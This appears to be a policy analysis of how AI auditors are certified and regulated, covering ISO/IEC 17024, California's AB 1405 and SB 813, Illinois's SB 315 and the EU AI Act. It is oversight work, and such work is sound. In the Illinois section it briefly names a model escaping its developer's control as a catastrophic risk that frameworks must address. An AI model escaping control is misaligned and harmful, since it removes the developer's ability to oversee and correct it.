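UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, accredited its first certifier of individual AI auditors on August 18, 2026, when it extended PECB's accreditation (PECB, 2026). PECB trains and certifies professionals, and its accreditation now covers certificates for people who lead audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and for people who set up those systems. TRECCERT, another certifier, has accreditation for the same two kinds of certificate from ANAB, a North American accreditor.

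Both accreditors used ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. Such a body first does a job analysis to find out what tasks the work involves and what knowledge and skills each task needs. The results determine what goes into the exam. If auditors of AI management systems spend much of their time judging risk assessments, an exam that mostly tests recall of clause numbers doesn't fit the job.

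The exam must also be valid, meaning that it measures the skills it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning that a candidate's result doesn't depend much on which version she takes or who marks it. An exam can be reliable without being valid. For example, every examiner could agree on a candidate's score in a memory test that had little to do with auditing.

ISO/IEC 17024 treats training and certification by the same organisation as a threat to impartiality. A training company wants its students to pass, and an examiner who knows the course may reward candidates for repeating it. Under the 2012 edition, a certifier that also offers training must keep it independent of certification, and can't make its own course compulsory if equivalent training exists elsewhere. These rules matter for PECB, which works with more than 2,100 trainers.

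Certified people must also periodically prove that they are still competent. The standard lets each scheme choose the method and the interval, and an interval that suits welders may be much too long for AI auditors.

A new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 came out on March 31, 2026. In *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, Melconian (2026) describes stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest, more detailed exam requirements and clearer recognition of remote testing. The edition also has the first clauses on AI in this family of standards, which cover how certifiers use it, for instance to write questions, mark answers or watch candidates during a remote exam. Certifiers must check the AI's results and keep suitable human oversight. The clauses don't set out what an AI auditor should know.

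ANAB will assess its existing certifiers under the new edition from October 2027 and has set a final deadline of March 31, 2029. PECB is accredited under the 2012 edition. Melconian, who runs a company that sells AI services to certifiers, urges them to start preparing now. This is probably good advice, but it also serves the company's commercial interests.

Few accreditation bodies have much experience accrediting organizations that certify people in any field. ANSI's *Global Trends in the Certification of Persons* reports a 2024 survey of 49 accreditation bodies, 80% of which had accredited ten or fewer of these organizations. ANAB had accredited the most, with 90.

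### Comparing the credentials

The accreditation announcements from PECB and TRECCERT don't specify the experience candidates need or what the exams cover. TRECCERT offers its certificates online, on demand and with remote supervision, at a standard price of €699. The price and format make them accessible to people in small firms and distant countries.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, has clearer entry requirements for its Advanced in AI Audit credential. According to ISACA's *Elevate Your Skills and Credibility in AI Auditing*, a candidate needs an active certificate in IT auditing, internal auditing or public accounting, experience auditing or advising on IT, and some technical experience with AI. ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* later widened the list of qualifying certificates. ISACA assumes that candidates can already audit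 and tests their knowledge of AI. Its requirements would exclude many of the journalists and researchers who exposed early faults in AI systems.

ISACA's AAIA exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to Global Knowledge's *AAIA Exam ISACA Cerification*. It covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Candidates have an average of 100 seconds per question, which is enough time to recognise a conflict of interest but not to find a contradiction in a company's records. Holders renew the credential every three years through continuing education rather than by retaking the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*.

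ForHumanity writes audit schemes for compliance with particular AI regulations, which give its auditors more specific criteria than general knowledge of AI would. In May 2026, the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors was developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training courses, according to Brown. Recognising courses could help newcomers avoid bad ones, but it wouldn't show that a graduate can audit.

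None of these organisations clearly requires a candidate to carry out an audit in front of an examiner. ISO/IEC 17021-1, however, requires a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor conduct an audit and judge whether she can apply her knowledge before a certification body authorises her. The body must then observe its auditors on site from time to time and review their reports.

Personal certificates can therefore help firms meet the rules that apply to them. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to show that each auditor has recognised qualifications in AI management systems. An accredited certificate could serve as that qualification, and the observed audit then tests how the auditor works.

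The observation has its own limits. The evaluator usually works for the certification body, which needs auditors in order to earn fees. A new employer would also have to assess the auditor again. The observation covers only audits of management systems, so an auditor could do well without testing an AI model. Anyone hiring her for a bias audit would need other evidence of her skill, such as results from a practical exam with planted faults.

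## American laws on who may audit AI

California and Illinois both passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, but neither state requires AI auditors to hold any of these certificates. California decided who may sell certain audits, though it doesn't require anybody to buy one. Some companies in Illinois must buy audits, but the state did not set up a list of people qualified to do them.

California's legislators had already tried to require audits. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 1 hearing, describes bills to require outside audits of frontier AI, automated decision systems, healthcare software or companion chatbots. By then, two had become law without their audit requirements, the governor had vetoed another, and the rest were pending. Committee staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, which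 standards auditors must apply and who holds them to account. AB 1405 and SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, provide some of those rules.

### Which audits AB 1405 covers

From January 1, 2029, auditors must register with California's Government Operations Agency before they offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

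California already requires the largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish and follow a safety framework. An auditor who checks a developer's compliance with this requirement would have to register, even if the developer chose to have the audit. Someone who only calculates impact ratios for New York City's hiring law wouldn't have to, because California doesn't require those calculations. It is less clear whether an evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities would have to register. That may depend on whether the developer relies on those tests to comply with state law.

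The rules in the 2025 drafts applied only to audits that a state statute required. No state statute required audits of private companies, so the registry would have had little to regulate. The final version covers more audits, although legislators weakened other parts of the bill.

The California Legislature's wording leaves some doubt about whether a company's own audit staff are covered. The Legislature didn't mention outsiders when it defined a covered audit, but it defined an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party". A court would probably find that internal audits aren't covered, and the agency could settle the matter by regulation.

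### What a registered auditor must disclose

An auditor must list its contact details, services, certifications and the California laws under which it conducts audits. Its written procedures must name any standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or reliability of its methods. It may redact trade secrets. It must report important changes within 90 days and print its registration number on its advertisements.

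Customers could use these entries to compare auditors, but they would have to judge the answers themselves. The law requires no exam, minimum experience or training, and it doesn't require the agency to check whether an auditor's methods are any good. Members of an audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, but the audit firm decides whether they do when it assigns them.

AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards later, including standards of competence, which registered auditors would have to follow. A practical test with planted faults might fall under that power, though the law doesn't mention one.

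The requirements for audit reports are more demanding. Where appropriate, the auditor must describe measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. She must also state whether the auditee has followed its own safety protocols, as far as the audit covers them, and sign a statement that she followed the law.

The most useful requirement in California's AB 1405 may be that auditors list their audits' limitations, including anything within scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in their access. New York's bias auditors often struggled to get data from vendors, and readers of their reports couldn't always tell what was missing. But under AB 1405, an auditor only has to give the report to the auditee, and neither of them has to publish it.

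The duty to suggest fixes fits awkwardly with ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars a certification body's auditors from recommending particular solutions. A certification body could probably comply with both by deciding that such advice was not appropriate. Advice can also compromise the next audit, because an auditor who designs a control this year may have to judge it next year. AB 1405 forbids auditors to audit anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. A one-line suggestion would probably not count as design, but a detailed plan might.

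### How the independence rules changed

The following table compares the final law with the draft that legislators were considering in the summer of 2025:

| Subject | 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the auditee | Forbidden for 12 months after the audit | Forbidden, along with seeking or negotiating for one, while taking part in the audit |
| People who used to work for the auditee | No audit if the auditee had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | For 12 months, the firm can't assign anyone whose old job had a material connection to the subject of the audit |
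| Description of procedures | Detailed enough for outsiders to judge whether audits follow recognised standards | Names of the standards applied and the basis for claims about accuracy |
| False statements in reports | Expressly forbidden if material and deliberate | No separate ban, but a general duty of objectivity |
| Clients' secrets | Disclosure forbidden, with listed exceptions | No express rule |
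| Auditing one's own work | No express ban | Forbidden |
| Removal from the register | No stated procedure | Possible for any violation |
| Start date | 2027 | 2029 |

The weaker job rule is probably the most important change. Under the final text, an auditor could sign a favourable report and ask the client for a job a few days later. In the false-pass model, the prospect of that job is part of g, the future benefit that a false pass would protect. Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator, who softens a report because of a job offer, would still break the law's general duty to report impartially, but this would be hard to prove if he waited until after the audit to negotiate for the job or accept it.

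One argument for the change is that a one-year ban would deter some experts from auditing, particularly in frontier AI, where few employers need their skills. Another is that the draft had to override California's general prohibition on agreements that stop people from taking a new job. A shorter ban that applied only to lead auditors might have been a reasonable compromise.

The narrower rule on former employees is easier to defend. Someone who sold advertising for a developer last year has little reason to protect its safety team, but someone who built its safeguards would be judging former colleagues and perhaps her own work. However, the rule applies only to individuals, so a firm whose senior partner recently ran the developer's safety department can still take the job and send others, unless the general ban on ties that impair independence applies.

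### Complaints and removal

Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website. The agency must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and share it with other state agencies when they need it for enforcement. It may investigate an alleged violation, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

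Removal would be a serious punishment, since an unregistered auditor can't sell covered audits. In the false-pass model, it raises L, the auditor's loss on exposure. But AB 1405 does little to raise q, the chance of exposure, because the agency doesn't have to inspect finished audits. The agency could easily end up like the New York City department in charge of the hiring law, which relied on complaints and received two in two years.

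Complaints about an auditor are most likely to come from its own staff. People outside the audit will seldom have grounds for a complaint if they can't read the report, and a client has no reason to complain about a lenient one. AB 1405 forbids audit firms from silencing or punishing employees who report violations to the agency, the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. TechNet and other industry groups argued, in comments collected by the California Legislature, that this protection was unnecessary because state and federal laws already covered whistleblowers. They may be right that much of it overlaps with existing law, but without inspections the registry depends heavily on employees' reports.

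### Separate treatment for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register before they conduct covered audits, but the law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow California's accountancy law and the professional conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Their reports must still address the required subject matter.

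If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy. The board then investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

This arrangement keeps two authorities from writing conflicting ethics rules for the same people. The board had warned legislators in 2025 that the bill could cause overlapping oversight and inconsistent audits. Accountants also have more experience than most AI specialists in documenting evidence and refusing improper requests from clients.

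An accounting licence isn't a test of AI knowledge. Accountants' professional standards require competence, so a firm shouldn't accept work it can't do, but the firm is again the first to judge its own ability. The European platform audits give reason for caution, because large accounting firms handled procedures better than questions about the effects of algorithms. Treating accountants separately may also help their firms win business if customers assume that an accountant's licence proves more than an AI specialist's registration.

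### Whether registration came too early

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called AB 1405 premature. According to an August 2025 summary by the California Legislature, they argued that the bill would impose audits before there were comprehensive standards, enough qualified auditors or clear oversight. They expected costly and inconsistent audits that would damage trust in AI and in auditing. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, made a similar complaint and preferred impact assessments to compulsory audits of private companies.

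Part of this objection doesn't apply to AB 1405, which doesn't require any company to have an audit. Opponents may have feared that the bill's registry would make later audit requirements easier to pass, which was one of the registry's purposes. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber's coalition also asked for certified professionals who would face consequences for misconduct and owe their clients confidentiality. That is an argument for stricter rules on auditors. The final law has a procedure for removing auditors, but it doesn't require certification and omits the draft's confidentiality rule.

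Supporters replied that a young profession needs some structure to grow. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, expected new auditors to appear as demand rose and thought a public list would help companies that had never bought an audit. In an April 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, committee staff pointed out that New York's hiring law had already created a market for auditors, and that companies' tests of their own systems were just as unregulated. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy called the bill's "very basic requirements" a starting point. Shea Brown, whose company BABL AI sells audits, also testified for the bill.

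New York's record partly supports both sides. It shows that auditors will enter a market before anyone has agreed on standards, as Oakland Privacy expected, but that some will make elementary mistakes, as the Chamber feared. A registry without a skills test would not have prevented those mistakes, but the city could at least have used it to identify the auditors and remove the worst.

The state also has to pay for the registry. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, including staff, a website and complaint handling. That estimate predates the final text, which added the rules on investigation and removal.

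Registration fees may not exceed the cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover the full cost, each auditor would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year with 200 registered, or $5,000 to $10,000 with 1,000. Although the scheme has no entrance exam, even the lower fees could exclude a journalist or a two-person firm, so the state may need to subsidise the registry or charge smaller auditors less.

### Expert auditors under SB 813

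SB 813 comes closer to certification. It lets the state designate as independent verification organizations (IVOs) auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing suitable measurements. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by January 1, 2028.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists what the agency must at least consider:

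- **Competence.** Can the applicant assess a system's risks, explain its methods and engage people with enough technical expertise?
- **Conflicts of interest.** Does it identify and manage them, including financial ties that could affect its judgement?
- **Independence.** Is it free of operational or management dependence on the assessed company, and of that company's control over its conclusions?

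An IVO may accept a reasonable market fee from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The IVO still has an incentive to please the company so that it will be hired again.

Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. This gives the agency something concrete to judge, if its staff can tell good benchmarks from bad ones. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers would bring needed knowledge, but their employers would benefit from lenient criteria. Competition between the companies might help if each wanted strict tests for the others, but they could just as easily agree on lenient tests for everyone.

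The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence or integrity. Including cybersecurity is sensible because IVOs may hold developers' secrets. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence.

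Hiring an IVO is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer might still want an IVO's report to reassure customers or insurers. If someone sues the developer over harm, a court may treat an audit that follows the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

### The legal protection that SB 813 lost

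The first version of SB 813, in 2025, offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's drafts, describes a plan for the attorney general to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified product later injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

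This was similar to the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose, with a legal reward for taking part. It would have created demand for certification without a mandate, since large developers highly value protection from lawsuits. It would also have given developers more reason to choose a certifier with easy standards, and people harmed by their products would have had to overcome a presumption based on that certifier's work.

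Legislators dropped the presumption and instead planned a state commission, which was to write two levels of standards by June 2026. One level was for minimum legal compliance, and the advanced level was for systems that went well beyond it. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have applied the advanced standards.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet worried that a Californian definition of good practice would conflict with those of other states, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot scheme in Connecticut. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, replied that a standing commission could update standards as technology changed, whereas detailed rules in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

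The final law has no commission and no two-level standards. It keeps the expert designation, relies on working groups and directs the agency to accept existing audits that meet its requirements. These changes answer much of the criticism but narrow SB 813's role. California will have criteria for recognising good auditors, but the auditors will still decide much of what counts as a good AI system, using whatever standards they choose.

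### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the only one of the three to require an independent audit. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for such audits, publicly supported the bill.

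SB 315 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It must also hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

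Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the audited company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

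These conditions are sensible, but the developer decides whether an auditor meets them, as platforms do under Europe's Digital Services Act. Illinois has no registry, exam or approval process for auditors. The ban on financial interests probably rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the ban covers an auditor that earns large consulting fees from the developer or, like METR, uses free computing credit from AI companies.

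#### Access to evidence

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. This would give her a stronger right to materials than New York's bias auditors have. The act doesn't expressly entitle her to interview staff or test models, so a developer and its auditor might disagree about whether either counts as "materials".

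To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or from copying or removing documents. Such rules are understandable when the evidence includes details of unreleased models. But they would make it hard to review the audit afterwards, because the auditor may have few working papers to show. They could also cause problems for an auditor who examines the same framework under Californian law, which requires her to keep the documentation behind her results for ten years.

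#### What the audit decides

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements for frameworks and disclosure. She describes any material departures, assesses the developer's internal controls, explains her methods, and lists the people who took part and any conflicts of interest they had. The lead auditor signs the results.

This audit mainly checks compliance, not whether a model is safe. The developer writes its own framework, so it can comply more easily by promising less, as in audits of AI management systems. The act limits this problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and the security of model weights, but it doesn't set the thresholds.

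#### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must normally say what kind of information it removed and why. It may redact on the same grounds when officials ask for access to the report. The state may therefore have to judge an audit without seeing the most important evidence, like readers of METR's work on Anthropic.

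A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish the report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. If an audit uncovered something damaging, paying the penalty might cost the developer less than publishing the report. However, the attorney general would know which developer had failed to file a report, whereas New York City can't easily tell which employers need a bias audit.

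The Illinois act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. She might still be sued for breach of contract or lose her good reputation, but the state has no register of auditors to remove her from.

### A profession that doesn't exist yet

A newspaper column reprinted in Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that SB 315 "describes a profession that does not exist". The objection has considerable merit. Accountants have generally accepted standards for collecting evidence and reporting conclusions, but no comparable standards exist for deciding whether a developer's safeguards against biological weapons are adequate. An accounting firm may know how to audit but lack the technical knowledge, while a group that tests frontier models may have the reverse problem.

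The objection is less convincing as a reason to wait. The law covers only very large developers, so Illinois doesn't need hundreds of audit firms in 2028. METR and other evaluators already do related work, and an accounting firm could hire or partner with such specialists. A fixed deadline also gives people a reason to train. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the requirement takes effect, which would give auditors practice.

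The greater danger is that audits will happen on time but be poor. With few auditors to choose from and nobody outside the developer checking their competence, the first reports could set a low standard for later ones. Illinois could reduce this risk by accepting only auditors that California has designated as IVOs, if California's criteria are demanding. The timing would be tight, because those criteria are due the day Illinois's audit requirement begins.

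### Proposals in Congress and other states

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to audit them twice a year, and to give it access to staff and unredacted records. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, receive their findings, and suspend or revoke licences.

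This design would fill the main gaps in the state laws. Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, and California has a way to recognise experts but does not require anyone to hire them. The design would also concentrate a lot of power in one federal body. It is still a discussion draft and may change before any vote.

If Congress does pass such a law, Illinois can avoid duplicate audits by accepting compliance with it as compliance with SB 315, provided that the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent.

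Anthropic has proposed a different way to pay evaluators. In June 2026 it called for compulsory independent evaluation, and suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators and either fund them or arrange a shared pool of money. A pool would weaken the link between a favourable report and an evaluator's next fee, as central payment was meant to do in the Gujarat trial. Anthropic would be among the companies evaluated, but this part of its proposal would reduce its own influence over evaluators.

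Other measures are less developed. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study. California's Assure Act, proposed in December 2026, and the federal FRONTIER Act have not passed, so they do not yet change anything for auditors.

| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who may do it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 | Nobody | For covered audits from 2029, registered auditors, with no exam | The auditee may pay the auditor, and auditors pay a yearly registration fee |
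| California's SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors can seek designation as IVOs under criteria due by 2028 | The assessed company may pay a market fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | An outside auditor with demonstrated competence, chosen by the developer | The developer may pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | IVOs with a federal licence | The developer would hire the IVO |

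## Differences between countries that block common audit rules

Larkfield, the fictional British maker of CV-screening software, would face five sets of rules if it sold its product in New York City, the EU, Britain, Singapore and South Korea. Only New York's rules would require anyone to hire an outside auditor. A basic obstacle for governments that want to accept each other's audits is therefore that many of them don't require audits.

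Legal texts show where two systems contradict each other. They are weaker evidence of how much the contradictions matter in practice, since regulators sometimes interpret differently worded duties the same way or don't enforce them.

### What the EU lets companies check for themselves

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. They include AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and policing. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. That doesn't always mean hiring someone. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, set out which procedure applies to which system:

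| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Hiring, education, essential services and the other listed uses | The provider |
| AI in medical devices, toys and similar products | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

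Larkfield would therefore assess its own software, even though a bad score could lose someone a job. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, also criticise the treatment of AI in regulated products. They argue that a classification based on older product laws doesn't take enough account of risks specific to AI.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new act of parliament. Under Article 43, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of qualified auditors could become a reason not to require audits.

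### What a notified body must prove

Article 31 is the closest thing in the Act to an entry standard for auditors. It applies to organisations, not individuals, and has four main parts:

- **Independence.** A notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It and its assessors can't help to design, develop or market high-risk AI, and can't do consultancy work that conflicts with their judgement.
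- **Competence.** It must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff with knowledge of the relevant types of AI. It may subcontract tasks, but must know enough to judge the subcontractor's work.
- **Liability.** It needs suitable insurance unless the state assumes the liability.
- **Location.** It must be established under the law of an EU member state.

Article 31's independence rules are stricter than New York's, which don't mention competitors, but its competence rules are vaguer than those of ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for firms that certify AI management systems. Article 31 doesn't specify any years of experience, hours of training or practical test, so a lot depends on the national authority that applies it.

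A member state's notifying authority checks an applicant that wants to become a notified body, or asks the national accreditation body to do so, and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it isn't. A provider may then choose any notified body that covers its type of system, so a Dutch body's certificate is valid in Portugal.

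This arrangement already makes one audit count in 27 countries, but it also lets a provider look for the most lenient body in the EU. The Act has two measures that give some protection against this, though neither would catch a body that never refuses approval. Notified bodies must tell each other when they refuse, suspend or withdraw approval of a provider's quality management system, and the Commission can investigate a body and suspend its designation if the member state won't act.

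Bodies from outside the EU have a much harder time qualifying. Under Article 39, they may do this work only if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet Article 31 or an equivalent standard. A British laboratory could not qualify without such an agreement, however good its biometric testers were. Subcontracting also looks difficult, because subcontractors must meet Article 31 too, and a literal reading would include its rule on location. A large firm can get around this by opening a properly staffed company in Dublin or Amsterdam, but a firm of five people probably can't.

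### Later deadlines and one finished standard

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed them and came into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for hiring, biometrics and the other listed uses. The rules will apply to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Systems already on sale may stay outside the rules for longer, because the Act generally covers them only after a significant change in design.

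Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", so a regulator who thinks it has broken the matching part of the law must prove it. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and conformity assessment. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

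One of the planned standards, EN 18286, is ready. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of high-risk providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in saying that it "changes everything", since it is only one of a planned set. EN 18286 gained legal effect on October 14, 2026, when the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development that month.

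The gap matters most for biometrics. A provider can assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied the relevant standards, which it can't do while most of them don't exist. Unless more standards or the Commission's substitute specifications appear by December 2027, every new high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment. Notified bodies would then have more systems to assess and few agreed criteria for assessing them.

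Larkfield's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough to meet Article 17 of the Act, because the standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the Act's quality management system, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An AI management system helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, whereas Article 17 concerns legal requirements for a product. The law firm Freshfields adds that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover the Act's conformity assessment, CE marking (the label for products that meet EU rules) or reporting to authorities. The certificate is still useful preparation, since Larkfield could reuse many of its records on risks, roles and complaints.

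### Few signs of a ready supply of notified bodies

It is unclear how many bodies EU countries have designated under the AI Act. Company announcements are a poor guide because they may report accreditation, which only supports an application for designation. For example, DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* describes the company as the first laboratory accredited under the Act, after the Dutch accreditation council approved it for biometric systems. A national authority must still designate the laboratory and notify the Commission, which publishes the official list.

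Other evidence suggests that the process was at an early stage in 2026, although the rules on notified bodies had applied since August 2025. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reported that in July the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies was still urging Germany to set up efficient notification procedures quickly. According to an EU document published by IPEX, the Commission planned to write guidelines on the competences and designation of notified bodies. Bodies that already assess medical devices and other products have until January 28, 2028, to apply for designation under the AI Act.

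The TÜV companies will start regular operation of a voluntary AI certification programme in 2027 without waiting for compulsory work, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The programme's pilot involved the police of Baden-Württemberg and a nursing-advice product. The association reports that 73% of respondents to its survey considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important, though its members sell such certificates. The programme's certificates don't replace assessments that the Act assigns to a notified body.

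### Evaluators of general-purpose models

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from high-risk systems, and doesn't require notified bodies to assess them. Developers can instead sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models.

Signatories to the code promise to have independent external evaluators test a model for severe risks, as well as testing it themselves. An evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, be skilled and experienced in testing models, have suitable information security, and agree to protect commercial secrets. Signatories also promise to give evaluators adequate time and access, which can include versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

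A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer some reason to set its requirements high and its deadline short. The developer also judges who is qualified, as it does under Illinois's law. An official list of competent evaluators would make it much harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't find one.

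Unlike Illinois, the EU can check the models itself. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Signing the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models.

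### Five approaches in Asia

China requires the most checking of the five Asian countries considered here, but the state makes the final decision, and an outside tester's report is only one input to it. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The Chinese standard with the 95% refusal rule, which Hadfield and Clark discuss, sets the tests. The company may run them itself or hire an outside tester, and the regulator can then test the service too.

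Since May 2025, China has also required companies that handle the personal data of more than ten million people to audit their compliance with data protection law at least every two years. They can normally use their own staff, but regulators can order an outside audit after a serious problem. The same outside firm may not audit a company more than three times in a row, whereas a European platform can keep its auditor for ten years.

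South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, including systems used in hiring. Companies must manage risks, explain results where possible, provide human oversight and keep records. They must also try to have these systems verified or certified in advance, but certification is not required. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, offers a voluntary certificate. Fines under the law reach only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

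Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties and doesn't require audits. The government relies on guidelines for businesses, and its AI Safety Institute publishes advice on testing but doesn't license testers. Singapore has also kept AI testing voluntary, with AI Verify as a common toolkit and a growing group of private testing firms.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary too, but from 2027 its data protection rules will require organisations that the government classes as significant handlers of personal data to have a yearly audit and check that their algorithms don't endanger people's rights. India also has a relevant model in cybersecurity, where CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, keeps a list of approved auditors and gives applicants practical tests. These tests are close to the exam with planted faults that would suit AI auditors.

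| Country | Is an outside check compulsory? | Who tests? | Who approves the testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Official review for some generative AI services | The company or a firm it hires, and then the state | The regulator judges the results; firms that issue certificates need state approval |
| South Korea | No, but the law encourages certification of high-impact AI | Private firms and standards bodies | No compulsory licence |
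| Japan | No | Companies and private firms | No general scheme |
| Singapore | No | Companies and private testing firms | No general scheme |
| India | Not for AI as such; yearly data audits for some organisations from 2027 | Private auditors | The audited organisation chooses; CERT-In approves security auditors |

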